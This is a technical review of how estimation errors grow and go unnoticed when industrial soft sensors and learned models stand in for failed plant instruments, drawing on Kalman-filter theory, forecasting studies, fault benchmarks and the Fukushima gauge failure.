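Random errors add up much more slowly than constant ones. If the meter's error took a new random value every hour, with a typical size of 1 cubic metre, the errors would partly cancel. The level error would grow with the square root of time, typically reaching about 0.3 metre after 10 hours.

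A manual check can correct most of this error. Suppose a worker measures the true level after 5 hours and finds it 0.5 metre above the display. Entering the measured level resets the error to zero. The gap also means that the calculation misses about 1 cubic metre an hour, so the engineers can add that amount to the inflow. The error will then grow far more slowly as long as the meter's fault stays the same.

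### How often a real reading has to arrive

*Autoregressive long-horizon prediction of plasma edge dynamics* (2025) shows the effect of such resets in a learned model of the edge of a fusion plasma. The researchers reset the model to the true state every 100 steps. The error generally climbed between resets and dropped at each one.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), worked out how often readings must arrive to keep a Kalman filter's error from growing without limit, with wireless sensor networks in mind. In their model, each reading reaches the filter with probability λ, independently of the others. When a reading arrives, the filter uses it to correct its estimate. Otherwise, the filter runs only its prediction step.

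They proved that there is a critical value of λ. Above it, the expected squared error stays bounded, and below it, the expected squared error can grow without limit. For a plant with a single unstable state, meaning one quantity with a above 1, the critical value is

λ = 1 − 1/a².

The minimum arrival rate λ is about 17% for a = 1.1, 36% for a = 1.25 and 75% for a = 2. The formula holds because an outage of n steps multiplies the squared error by a²ⁿ, while the chance of an outage that long is (1 − λ)ⁿ. If a²(1 − λ) is below 1, that chance falls faster with n than the squared error grows. When a is 1 or less, as in the water tank, any regular supply of readings keeps the error bounded.

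The threshold is easier to interpret as an average time between readings than as a share of readings, because sampling more often barely changes that time. With hourly steps and a = 1.1, the 17% threshold means one reading every 5.8 hours on average. With one-minute steps, the same plant has a = 1.0016 and a threshold of 0.32%, which means one reading every 5.3 hours.

A bounded error can still be large. Sinopoli and colleagues also give a lower limit on the expected squared error, which for a single state is Q / (1 − (1 − λ)a²), where Q is the variance of the random disturbance in one step. If a = 1.1 and 18% of readings arrive, just above the threshold, the expected squared error is at least 128Q, so the typical error is more than 11 times the typical one-step disturbance. If half the readings arrive, the lower limit on the typical error is only about 1.6 times that disturbance.

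The threshold also depends on how the error is averaged. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the expected squared error and the expected absolute error have different critical probabilities. For a single state, the absolute error grows by a factor of a with each missed reading, rather than a², so its threshold is 1 − 1/a, or about 9% when a = 1.1. When between 9% and 17% of readings arrive, the expected absolute error stays bounded, but a few very long outages are enough to make the expected squared error unbounded. Neither average describes well the longest outage that actually happens, which the plant has to survive.

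Real outages also come in bursts, because a sensor that has just failed is likely to still be broken a minute later. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, modeled these bursts using the chance that a working link fails at the next step and the chance q that a failed link recovers. For a single state, the error stays bounded only if a²(1 − q) < 1. This condition depends on how long outages last, not on how often they begin.

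With a = 1.1 as before, a sensor that works 95% of the time but takes ten steps on average to recover has q = 0.1. Then a²(1 − q) is 1.09, so the expected squared error is unbounded. A sensor that works only 60% of the time but recovers in 2.5 steps on average has q = 0.4, which gives 0.73, so its error stays bounded. Ranking these two sensors by percentage of missing data, the figure most descriptions of plant records give, would put them in the wrong order.

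*Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) calculated the critical probability for a much wider class of linear systems. All these results assume that the filter has the correct linear model of the plant, that disturbances average out to zero, and that the filter can detect which readings arrived. A fouled probe breaks the last assumption because the filter counts its bad readings as arrivals.

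The water tank breaks the assumption about disturbances. Suppose an engineer configures the filter for random level changes of 0.02 metre an hour beyond what the flow meters show. After 10 hours without a reading, the filter reports a typical error of 0.06 metre, but the actual error is 1 metre. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, notes that a Kalman filter's stated uncertainty depends on the accuracy of its model. The filter's error estimate is therefore least useful when the model is wrong.

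Sinopoli and colleagues note that measurement arrivals may be correlated with one another and with the state. Their example is a pursuit game in which the sensors lose a target as it nears the edge of the network. The equivalent in a plant is an analyser that cuts out at high concentrations, and the formula does not cover this case.

### Learned models and long forecasts

A neural network has no single a. Its closest counterpart is the sensitivity L, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. If the model's error in a single step is never more than ε, the error after k steps is at most

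ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

*Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves this by showing that each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most ε. The sum is the same as before, with ε in place of w, so the figures of 9.2, 24 and 88.5 still apply. The constant disturbance in the earlier examples reaches this limit exactly, so no tighter limit is possible without further assumptions about the errors.

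The limit is hard to use in practice. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) takes L from the real plant, and its proof needs ε to hold at every state the prediction passes through. Recorded data cannot confirm this, because those states include ones the plant never reached. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) takes L from the learned model instead. A proof of that kind needs ε to hold only at the plant's true states, which engineers can at least sample from old records. But the worst-case L of a large network may be far above 1, and then the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* therefore treats its measured sensitivity as a practical monitor, not a guarantee.

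There are two common ways to forecast many steps ahead. A recursive forecast predicts one step, feeds the result back in and repeats, as Simethy and colleagues' STDiff does. A direct forecast predicts the value at the chosen horizon in one go, using only real readings. *LeapTS* (2026) compares the error limits of the two methods. The recursive limit is the sum above, and the direct limit is ε(P), the model's error when it predicts P steps ahead in one jump. Errors do not compound in direct forecasts, but ε(P) usually grows with P because the distant future is harder to predict.

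In *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control*, Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on 20 months of minute-by-minute emission readings from a cement kiln and tested them on two later months. Each model used the last 25 minutes of readings to forecast the next 60 minutes. The recursive forecasts diverged from the real readings within the first few minutes, and some had the wrong trend from the first step.

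The direct forecasts did better, but only for a short time. Over 3,000 randomly chosen moments, their average error on nitrogen oxides levelled off near 7% after about 9 minutes. For carbon monoxide it reached about 7% after 6 minutes, and for carbon dioxide it stayed below 2% for 15 minutes. Beyond these horizons the forecasts either fell back towards the average or diverged from the plant, so the levelling off does not show that they stayed reliable. Another of their models estimated nitrogen oxides from 20 minutes of the kiln's other signals, with an average error of 2%. The tests were not identical, but the gap suggests that working instruments elsewhere in the kiln are more useful than the missing sensor's own history.

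A direct forecast made only from past readings also fails to account for what the controller does during the outage, so b·u no longer cancels. When the controller opens the valve, the forecast does not change, so the controller may open it further, as it would with a thermometer stuck at 55 °C. A model that takes the control settings as inputs avoids this, but it usually has to run recursively.

Error growth also depends on how a recursive model represents the signal. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) compared models that predict the change at each step and add up the changes with models that predict the value itself. Averaged over six neural forecasters and sixteen datasets, the error after 336 steps was 14 times its first-step size for the summed changes and 5 times for the directly predicted values. Adding up changes amounts to setting a = 1, so no error ever fades. The paper's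 remedy is to shrink the running total slightly at every step, which caps the error. This suits a signal that returns to a usual value, but in the water tank it would also erase real changes in the level.

A small fitting error can have a similar effect. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) argues that if a model multiplies the current value by a fitted constant at each step, a small bias in that constant leads to exponential divergence over 365 daily steps, but this happens only if the fitted constant is above 1. With a true constant of 0.99 and a fitted constant of 1.01, a deviation that should shrink to 3% of its size over 365 steps grows to 38 times its size. With a fitted constant of 0.98, the predicted and actual deviations both shrink towards zero, and so does the difference between them. A tiny fitting error can therefore make a stable forecast diverge in slow plants, where the true constant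 is close to 1.

Direct forecasting is not always better than recursion, though. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) splits forecast error into unavoidable noise, bias from the form of the model, and variance from training on limited data, and shows that recursion multiplies the variance but does not always increase the bias. A model with one parameter shows why the variance grows. If the model is ŷ = b·y, its forecast h steps ahead is bʰ·y, and a small error in b changes that forecast by about h·bʰ⁻¹ times as much as it changes the one-step forecast. At 24 steps, this factor is about 2 for b = 0.9 and about 215 for b = 1.1.

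Green and colleagues tested very small networks on electricity transformer data, forecasting two steps ahead. The recursive models had lower average error than the direct ones, but their results varied more between training runs. Two steps is a very short horizon, so the test is weak evidence about an eight-hour outage. Green and colleagues also found that recursive forecasting tends to do better when most of the randomness is in the process, and direct forecasting when most of it is in the measurements.

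The most encouraging long-run result comes from the Avedøre wastewater plant. Simethy and colleagues ran their learned simulator for up to 1,000 steps, or about 33 hours, without correcting it. Its root-mean-square error grew by only 33% between 100 and 1,000 steps. Its predictions of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen were more accurate throughout than holding the last value, but its predictions of nitrous oxide and suspended solids were not. The equation predicts such slow error growth when a is below 1.

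However, the simulator received the control settings that the plant had used, and the test included only periods with no missing sensor readings, so the plant's controllers were reacting to real measurements throughout. Simethy and colleagues attribute the simulator's accuracy on oxygen to the aeration system's tight control of oxygen. If the oxygen probe failed and the controller used the simulator's value, that control would stop working properly. In the notation above, the data came from a plant with a − bK, but a plant with a failed sensor has only a. The pumped water tank would also look self-correcting in its historian, because a controller with a working sensor had always brought the level back.

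In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to imitate a physics simulator, which they used in place of a real tokamak, a type of fusion device. They then trained controllers inside those networks and tested them on the simulator. One network learned from runs that covered a narrow range of conditions. Increasing its training data from 500 to 5,000 runs cut its error within that range from 0.345 to 0.135 but raised its error outside it from 0.960 to 1.060.

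The network with the lowest overall forecast error, 0.381, did not produce the best controller. Its controller kept the plasma going for 90.5% of the test on average, while the controller from a network with an error of 0.708 lasted for 99.0%. Shi and colleagues trained one controller of each kind and tested it in six conditions, so the order could change in another run. These controllers also received correct readings during the test, unlike a controller in a plant with a failed sensor.

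Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that a control loop will settle. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, warn that an inaccurate soft sensor could cause the controller to destabilise the loop. They redesigned a type of recurrent network so that a standard mathematical test can cover the plant, the controller and the soft sensor together, and applied it to a simplified linear model of a boiler. The proof shows that the loop settles, though not necessarily at the right value, and it holds only as far as the linear model matches the boiler.

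### Estimates that fail together

Engineers might try to guard against errors by calculating the same quantity in several ways. Suppose they add a second model of the water tank's level, a neural network that, like the first model, uses the inflow meter's reading. When the meter under-reads, both estimates are too low. Let d be the part of the error that comes from the meter, and n₁ and n₂ the parts specific to each model. The errors are d + n₁ and d + n₂, and their difference is n₁ − n₂. Because d cancels, comparing the two models can't reveal the meter's error. Operators may see the estimates agree closely while the tank fills above the level that either model predicts.

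Voting between models has the same problem. Suppose a plant has three estimates, each wrong 1% of the time, and uses the middle one. If the faults are independent, at least two estimates are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. If half of each estimate's faults come from one shared meter, that figure rises about 17-fold, to 0.5%. A fourth or fifth model that uses the same meter would barely reduce it. Input sensor faults are also a problem for soft sensors generally, and *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) found that they substantially change which model performs best.

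Readings from separate instruments can also go wrong together if they depend on the same software, network equipment or clock. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which studies cameras, radar and laser scanners on self-driving cars, describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines them, and calibration faults that shift measurements while each sensor still appears healthy. A plant's network equipment and clocks have the same weak points. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that models can make correlated errors because they share training data, overlapping inputs or the same pre-trained foundation model. Two suppliers could therefore sell a plant soft sensors that look different but tend to be wrong at the same moments.

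One model's estimate can also be another model's input. Suppose a second tank of the same size sits upstream of the pumped tank and drains into it through an open pipe, losing a tenth of any excess water each hour. Both level sensors have failed, and nothing measures the flow between the tanks. The upstream model estimates that flow from its own calculated level, and the downstream model uses the estimate. One unmetered cubic metre of water enters the upstream tank each hour.

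After 24 hours, the upstream level is 0.92 metre above its estimate, and this error can never exceed 1 metre. The downstream level is 1.48 metres above its estimate and will keep rising by nearly 0.1 metre an hour. Together, the two errors account for all 24 cubic metres of missing water. An engineer who checked only the upstream model would see the error level off and might conclude that the arrangement was safe.

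When two models depend on each other, the combination can be unstable even though each is stable alone. Suppose two stages of a reactor heat each other, and the temperature model for each stage uses the other stage's temperature as an input. Each error carries over 0.9 of itself to the next hour and picks up 0.2 of the other:

e₁(k+1) = 0.9·e₁(k) + 0.2·e₂(k) + w
e₂(k+1) = 0.9·e₂(k) + 0.2·e₁(k) + w.

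While one thermometer works, the error at its stage is close to zero and the error at the other stage levels off at 10w. If both thermometers fail, the two errors stay equal and each follows e(k+1) = 1.1·e(k) + w. This is the runaway case, and each error reaches 88.5w after 24 hours. Testing the loss of each thermometer separately would show only the case where the error levels off. Repairing either thermometer brings the other stage's error back down.

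## Silent failure and why wrong estimates look normal

An error in a tank's estimated level does little harm if an alarm sounds while the error is still small. A silent failure is an error that raises no alarm because the wrong value looks plausible. Ordinary alarms compare a reading with fixed limits, and a model trained on normal operation tends to produce values well inside those limits.

Instruments can fail silently even when no model is involved. On the night of 11 March 2011, the reactor water-level gauge at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station kept showing the fuel under water for hours after the water had dropped below it. The gauge calculated the level from the pressure difference between two pipes. One pipe was supposed to stay full, and the water in the other followed the level in the reactor, so a smaller difference indicated a higher level.

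*Estimation of accident progression based on the data measured for Unit-1*, by the station's operator, TEPCO, gives the likely sequence. The water fell to the top of the fuel at about 18:10 and to the bottom at about 19:40. Steam leaking from the reactor then heated the pipe that was supposed to stay full and evaporated its water. This reduced the pressure difference, so the reading went up. At 21:19 the gauge showed the water 0.2 metres above the top of the fuel, and from 00:30 until about 06:00 it showed 1.3 metres above. A second gauge, working from 02:30, showed about 0.5 metres above.

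Both gauges gave steady readings within their range. The main sign of trouble was that the indicated level had risen while nobody was pumping water in. In May, workers tested the instrument, and TEPCO's *Correction of water level indicator (Fuel area)* (2011) reports that it was within its permitted error and that the true level was probably more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel. The readings were wrong because they relied on a full pipe, and the accident had emptied the pipe. A soft sensor's estimates can go wrong in the same way if any relation it learned from past data stops holding.

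### Gaps that coincide with abnormal operation

At Fukushima, the accident itself corrupted the measurement. Other sensors stop working under such conditions and leave a gap, so their data are missing not at random.

Suppose a plant runs abnormally 1% of the time, and one of its sensors is 20 times as likely to be out during those periods (2% of minutes, compared with 0.1% during normal operation). The table covers 100,000 minutes.

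| | Normal | Abnormal | Abnormal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All minutes | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Minutes with a reading | 98,901 | 980 | 0.98% |
| Minutes in a gap | 99 | 20 | 17% |

If the plant is abnormal for a share p of the time, and the sensor is r times as likely to fail during those periods as during normal operation, then the abnormal share of the gaps in its readings is pr / (pr + 1 − p). The sensor's overall failure rate cancels out, so this share is the same for a very reliable sensor as for a poor one. If p were 1% and r were 100, about half of the gap minutes would be abnormal.

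A model can train only on the minutes with a reading. Fewer than 1% of those are abnormal, so a model that always predicts normal values will have a low average error on them. Suppose it is typically 1 °C wrong in normal operation and 20 °C wrong in an upset, because it keeps predicting the normal temperature. Its average error is about 1.2 °C on the recorded minutes but 4.2 °C in the gaps, where the plant would use it. Even the 4.2 °C average understates the danger, because the estimate is nearly right in five of every six gap minutes and dangerously wrong in the other.

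When this sensor drops out, the chance that the plant is in an abnormal state rises from 1% to 17%. If the control system fills the gap with a normal-looking value, the operators lose that warning.

Other instruments can correct the estimate if they register the upset. Statisticians, somewhat confusingly, call data "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on values that were recorded. *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification* (2025) gives the example of heart-rate data that go missing more often when the wearer is inactive, which a motion sensor on the same person records. In a plant, a steam-pressure gauge that jumps during an upset could serve the same purpose, because a cross-sensor model can learn that high pressure goes with high temperature.

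To learn this, the model needs past upsets in which both sensors were working. The example has 980 such minutes, perhaps from only a handful of incidents, and engineers may remove some of them. Lawrence and colleagues note that engineers preparing data for a soft sensor usually detect and delete outliers, and readings from an upset can look very much like outliers.

If no other instrument registers the upset, no method can recover the true values from the record. For example, if an analyser cuts out above 50 mg/L, a peak of 60 mg/L and a peak of 600 mg/L would leave the same data. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic time series, makes this point about gaps that depend on extreme values or on the state of the system. In one of its tests, large values were more likely to be deleted. With half the data missing, the largest values appeared about a quarter as often as under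 random deletion, and every method did worse than it had with random gaps. The paper's own method was the best in all 30 comparisons, but this shows only that it came closer than the others to values the data could not determine.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization*, blame the way researchers train imputation models. Most methods train the model to reproduce the recorded values, or to make the filled-in data as a whole resemble the recorded data. Both approaches treat the record as a fair sample of what happened. Liao and colleagues instead train the model against the worst case among all data distributions within a set distance of the recorded one. Across ten datasets, with 10%, 50% or 90% of values missing, they report more accurate imputation for both random and non-random gaps.

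That distance is hard to choose for a plant. Liao and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, checking the model on values held back from training. In a plant, those values also come from periods when the sensor worked, so they can show how much recorded operation varies but not how far an unrecorded upset went beyond it.

Another approach is to treat missing readings as information about the system's state. *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data* (Sunesh, Ma and Nilol, 2026) does this with a year of speed readings from 147 road detectors in Seattle. Such detectors can drop out for minutes or hours at a time. The model tracks a hidden traffic state with a type of Kalman filter and gives each detector a probability of dropping out that depends on this state. When a detector stops reporting, the filter shifts its estimate towards the conditions in which that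 detector tends to drop out.

The first experiment tested whether the gaps carry any information by predicting which detectors would be missing at the next time step. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from recorded values alone scored 0.685, and predictions from the hidden state, itself predicted one step ahead, scored 0.784. The gaps therefore follow the state of the traffic to some extent. This could have a harmless cause, such as technicians doing maintenance when the roads are quiet, but even then the gaps would give the filter some information about the traffic.

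Using this information made the filled-in speeds only slightly more accurate. The root-mean-square error fell about 2%, from 4.264 to 4.177 miles per hour. Holding the last value gave an error of 7.364. In a second test, Sunesh and colleagues made artificial blackouts depend strongly on the traffic, and the error of a 30-minute forecast fell by 6.3%.

The 2% figure is weak evidence of the model's accuracy during real blackouts. The model had to be scored on hidden readings from detectors that were working at the time, because nobody knows the true speed where a detector had really failed. The method should help most during real failures, but no test on the same detector's record can measure its accuracy then.

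### Faulty inputs within the valid range

Operators can see a gap on a screen more easily than they can spot a sensor that keeps sending believable but wrong readings. A soft sensor that uses those readings can give a wrong estimate that also stays within its limits.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* introduced MuViS-C, a benchmark that measures how much damage such faults do. It has nine datasets from six fields, in which models estimate two kinds of particle pollution in Beijing, a person's heart rate, a battery's charge, a car tyre's temperature, the sideways speed of racing cars in three separate recordings, and a chemical concentration in a simulated plant called the Tennessee Eastman process.

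The researchers tested six models. XGBoost and CatBoost use decision trees, and the other four are neural networks. ModernTCN is convolutional, xLSTM-Mixer is recurrent, TST is a Transformer, and PatchTSMixer cuts each signal into patches and combines them with simple layers.

Each test corrupted one input signal in one of ten ways. The faults were a constant offset, random noise, occasional spikes, drift that grew in a straight line or a curve, multiplication by a constant or growing factor, sharp or soft clipping of the peaks, and freezing at a fixed value. Each fault had twenty levels of severity. The largest offset was three standard deviations, a common threshold for calling a reading anomalous, so a check using that threshold would often miss the smaller offsets.

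Every model did worse than always guessing the average in at least one of these settings. The table summarises the results across the nine datasets. The first column of figures gives each model's error with healthy inputs relative to the best model on each dataset, so a model that was best on every dataset would score 1.00. The second gives its average error under all the faults, as a multiple of its own error with healthy inputs. The third gives the same multiple when the system detects a dead input and replaces it with that signal's past average.

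| Model | Healthy error, relative to best | Error under faults | Error with the faulty input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 2.11 | 2.07 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.61 |
| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| TST | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| TST, trained on damaged signals | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| TST, trained with inputs left out | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
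| TST, trained on worst-case disturbances | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.28 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data, with the lowest error on six of the nine datasets, so an engineer choosing by test error would have picked it. It was also the least robust. On the tyre dataset, replacing one of the eleven inputs with that input's average raised the model's error from 2.4 to 11.2 on average. Always guessing the average tyre temperature would have given an error of about 8.3.

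The boosted-tree models XGBoost and CatBoost had the lowest actual errors under faults of all nine models, without any special training. One likely reason is that a decision tree only compares readings with set thresholds, so a reading far beyond the last threshold has the same effect as one just past it. In most neural networks, a larger input error can keep pushing the estimate further away.

The last three rows are versions of TST that the researchers trained to withstand faults. Faults increased their errors by a smaller proportion than the ordinary TST's, but their errors without faults were 20% to 33% higher. Much of the apparent gain therefore disappears in the actual errors under faults. Training on worst-case disturbances cut the error under faults by only 3% compared with the ordinary TST, and training on damaged signals cut it by 11%. Training with inputs left out raised it by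 about 10%.

That last method did far better when the system could detect the fault. When the system replaced the faulty input with its average, the model's error was only 3.4% higher than with no fault. The researchers had blanked random sets of inputs during training, so the model had learned to predict without any one of them. Most of the other models lost a lot of accuracy even after the system had found the fault and removed the bad signal. A plant that plans to remove faulty inputs therefore needs both a good detector and a model trained to run without those inputs.

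This model's recovery is also measured against a weak baseline, since its error with healthy inputs was 64% higher than ModernTCN's. With one input replaced, ModernTCN's error was 22% higher than this model's. A plant might run ModernTCN normally and switch to this model when it detects a fault, if its controller can tolerate a jump in the estimate.

Six of the nine models for the chemical plant stayed within 1% of their healthy error, but this is limited reassurance because even the best models had little accuracy to lose. With healthy inputs, their error on that dataset was about 76% of the error from always guessing the average. The dataset also has 33 inputs, so damage to one of them may hardly matter.

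MuViS-C corrupts only one sensor at a time. In a real plant, a fault in a shared power supply or network switch can corrupt several inputs at once, and the trees' robustness and the 3.4% figure may not hold then. The faults are also simulated, although their types come from surveys of how real sensors fail.

### Detecting a stuck sensor

A frozen signal was the most damaging fault in MuViS-C, raising the average model's error by 92%, compared with 7% for softly cut peaks. A frozen signal is also hard to detect from its values, and recovery depends on detecting the fault.

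Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, tested fault detection on hourly readings from twelve building electricity meters. Each model forecast the next reading, and the size of the gap between forecast and reading was the warning signal. Two of the models, Chronos-T5 tiny and TimesFM 2.5, were pre-trained foundation models that used the previous 48 hours. The other two were small models fitted to the meter data, Ridge regression and LightGBM, which builds decision trees. Wen and Chen then inserted six-hour faults of ten types into about 1% of the readings.

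All the models detected sudden spikes and drops comparatively easily but did poorly on flat signals, stuck readings, delayed responses and distorted daily patterns. A spike is far from any reasonable forecast, but a meter frozen at its last good value still shows a reasonable number, which may even be close to the true value for the first hour or two.

The foundation models scored slightly better overall than the fitted ones on one measure and had mixed results on another. At the alarm threshold Wen and Chen set, TimesFM flagged 63% of the faulty hours, but only about 4 in 100 of its alarms were correct. LightGBM flagged 36%, and about 7 in 100 of its alarms were correct. Operators would soon ignore alarms that are wrong this often.

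Stuck sensors would probably be even harder to detect in a live plant. Wen and Chen altered the readings but kept the forecasting models' inputs undamaged. In a live system, the stuck readings would enter the model's history, and a model with a flat recent history tends to forecast more of the same. The gap between forecast and reading would then shrink, so the sensor would look more normal the longer it was stuck.

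The study is limited because it used inserted faults on a small set of meters, did not fine-tune the foundation models, and scored only the gap between forecast and reading. A simpler check counts how long a reading has stayed exactly the same. This works for a sensor whose last digit normally keeps changing, but it gives false alarms where the control system routinely holds old values, as in the Agtrup wastewater data. It also misses a frozen sensor if electrical noise still changes the reading.

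### The lost cross-check

A plant with both a real sensor and a soft sensor for the same quantity can compare them. If the true value is x, the real sensor reads x + f, where f is its fault, and the soft sensor gives x + g, where g is the model's error. The difference between the two is f − g, so when the model is good and g is small, a large difference reveals a faulty sensor.

*From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* describes a fault-detection system by Darvishi and colleagues. They divided a plant's sensors into a reliable and an unreliable group and trained a small neural network to predict each unreliable signal from the reliable ones. A large difference between prediction and reading indicates a fault. A soft sensor cannot check an instrument this way once its estimate has replaced the reading. Only the estimate x + g remains, where x is the true value and g is the error, and nothing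 in the plant shows how large g is.

If the software stores the estimate where the sensor's reading used to go, without marking it as substituted, the fault detector compares the estimate with itself. The difference is exactly zero, which looks like perfect agreement.

The loss also depends on how many independent values the plant had for the same quantity. With three, engineers can see which one disagrees with the other two. With two, they can see a disagreement but not which value is right, and with one they have nothing to compare it with. Losing a sensor removes one independent value, and a soft sensor replaces it only if its inputs are independent of the remaining instruments.

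Comparing sensor readings can also lead a system to flag the wrong sensor. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013), whose examples include gas turbines in power plants, considers a temperature sensor that fails while the system is using it to check a velocity reading. The system then reports a fault in the velocity sensor. If the plant replaces suspect readings automatically, it will discard the correct velocity reading and use an estimate calculated from the broken temperature sensor.

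The model can also cause false alarms. *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) points out that a soft sensor's error can change when the plant moves to a different operating mode, even though nothing is wrong. Engineers could raise the alarm threshold to cover the mode with the largest error, but they would then miss small faults in the other modes.

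Comparing duplicate instruments may also miss faults that occur in several at once, as *Fault-Tolerant IoT System Using Software-Based "Digital Twin"* (2025) notes. The two gauges at Fukushima differed by 0.8 metres, so an operator comparing them might have doubted the exact level, but both put the water above the fuel.

A soft sensor can also reproduce errors in its training data, because engineers usually train it on readings from the sensor it may later replace. If a thermometer read 1 °C low throughout the training period, the model learned to read 1 °C low too. Comparing the two values does not reveal the error, because they agree. The error remains after the thermometer fails and the model replaces it.

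According to *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation*, experienced operators can recognise a false reading by checking it against related variables, which avoids needless shutdowns. If a thermometer shows 40 °C while the steam pressure and valve position suggest 60 °C, an operator will suspect the thermometer. This check works much less well on a soft sensor, which calculates its estimate from those same related variables, so a wrong estimate will still fit the other readings on the screen.

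A check that avoids this problem has to rely on something the model does not use. At Fukushima, the useful check was a simple physical calculation. TEPCO explains that the fall in the water level depended only on the heat still coming from the fuel and the amount of water in the system, so computer codes could predict it fairly reliably. The 18:10 and 19:40 times come from that calculation, which did not involve the gauge's pipes.

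Engineers could build a similar check into a soft sensor by leaving one informative instrument out of its inputs and comparing the estimate with that instrument during an outage. The model would lose some accuracy, but the plant would keep one independent reading to check it against.

### Drift

Drift is a slow change in the plant or its sensors that makes a once accurate model wrong. Probes age, suppliers change the raw material, and deposits build up in pipes. Each day's change is too small to stand out from ordinary noise, and the model keeps producing values in the usual range.

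The usual response is to maintain the model. Lawrence and colleagues describe how engineers monitor a soft sensor and, if it performs badly, retrain it on the latest data or change the algorithm. The engineers need true measurements both to detect poor performance and to retrain the model. Maintenance also takes time, and a plant that has certified a model may not be allowed to change it without repeating the validation.

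*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* proposes ROAM, a method that leaves the soft sensor unchanged and adds a correction to its output. The researchers tested it on a thickener in Nanjing, a settling tank 50 metres across that separates water from mining waste. Each minute, the soft sensor estimates the concentration of the sludge leaving the bottom of the tank from the feed flow, two pressures and two indicators of the operating phase.

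They trained seven types of model on normal operation only, then tested them under three kinds of change. A visible change, such as a long period of high load, shows up clearly in the inputs. An observation change is a fault in an input, such as a biased pressure sensor. A hidden change affects the process but leaves little trace in the inputs. Examples are a change in the slurry's properties or a failure in dosing the chemical that makes the solids clump. The table gives the average errors, in the paper's units, for XGBoost, a small recurrent network called a GRU, and the GRU with ROAM.

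| Model | Normal | Visible change | Observation change | Hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.051 | 23.1 |
| GRU | 0.027 | 0.672 | 2.341 | 23.0 |
| GRU with ROAM | 0.023 | 0.551 | 1.752 | 18.3 |
| GRU with ROAM, safety gates removed | 0.024 | 0.731 | 1.725 | 5.3 |

Hidden changes made the GRU's error about 850 times larger than in normal operation. All seven model types had errors between 22.8 and 24.4 on these changes, including XGBoost, which had handled the other changes almost perfectly. A better model would not have helped, because the information was not in the five inputs. Retraining the whole GRU cut its error on hidden changes by less than 1%, and retraining only its last layer cut it by less than 2%.

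ROAM divides the plant's running time into intervals, starting a new one after an event such as maintenance or a change of operating conditions. At the start of each interval, a language model reads the shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals, then judges how far each of five causes may be present: a fixed offset in a measurement, a scaling error, an unseen change in load, a change in how fast the process responds, and a change in the relation between the inputs and the estimated quantity. It gives each cause a direction, a strength and a confidence. ROAM multiplies the direction by the strength to get a starting estimate of the cause's size, and treats that estimate as less certain when the confidence is low.

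As the interval goes on, ROAM updates these five estimates in the way a Kalman filter does. It uses process signals and true measurements of the concentration that arrive late, as laboratory results do. It then calculates a correction c and applies part of it:

corrected value = original value + γ · α · c.

ROAM does this separately for measurement faults and process changes and adds the two corrections. The weight α is m / (m + s), where m is the estimated size of the change and s is its uncertainty. When m equals s, ROAM applies half the correction, and when m is a tenth of s, about 9%. The weight γ falls as the uncertainty grows and as the plant moves away from known operating conditions. If the evidence is poor, both weights shrink and the output returns to the original model's value. The formula scales c down but sets no fixed maximum, so operators would still want to set a limit on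 the correction, in units of concentration.

ROAM cut the error on hidden changes by about 20% for all seven model types. In a second test, on a simulated penicillin fermentation, it cut the error during process faults by 7% to 25%. A few results got slightly worse, such as the Transformer's error on observation changes in the thickener. The correction runs quickly, taking under 0.02 milliseconds per step in the thickener test.

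ROAM cut the GRU's error on hidden changes by 20%, but the corrected error was still nearly 700 times the original GRU's error in normal operation. An operator looking at either the original or the corrected estimate would have no reason to think that anything had happened.

Switching on parts of ROAM one at a time also showed where the improvement came from. On hidden changes, the late measurements alone gave about 54% of it, process signals about 43%, and the language model's reading of the records about 3%. The language model's share was larger for observation changes, at about 19%. Swapping in a different language model changed the errors by no more than 5%, which fits with its small role.

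ROAM's largest improvement comes from true measurements that arrive late, and two of its process signals also use the errors these measurements reveal. Every version tested had these measurements. Daily laboratory samples provide something similar, but the published results give little idea of how ROAM would perform at a plant whose failed sensor was its only source of true values.

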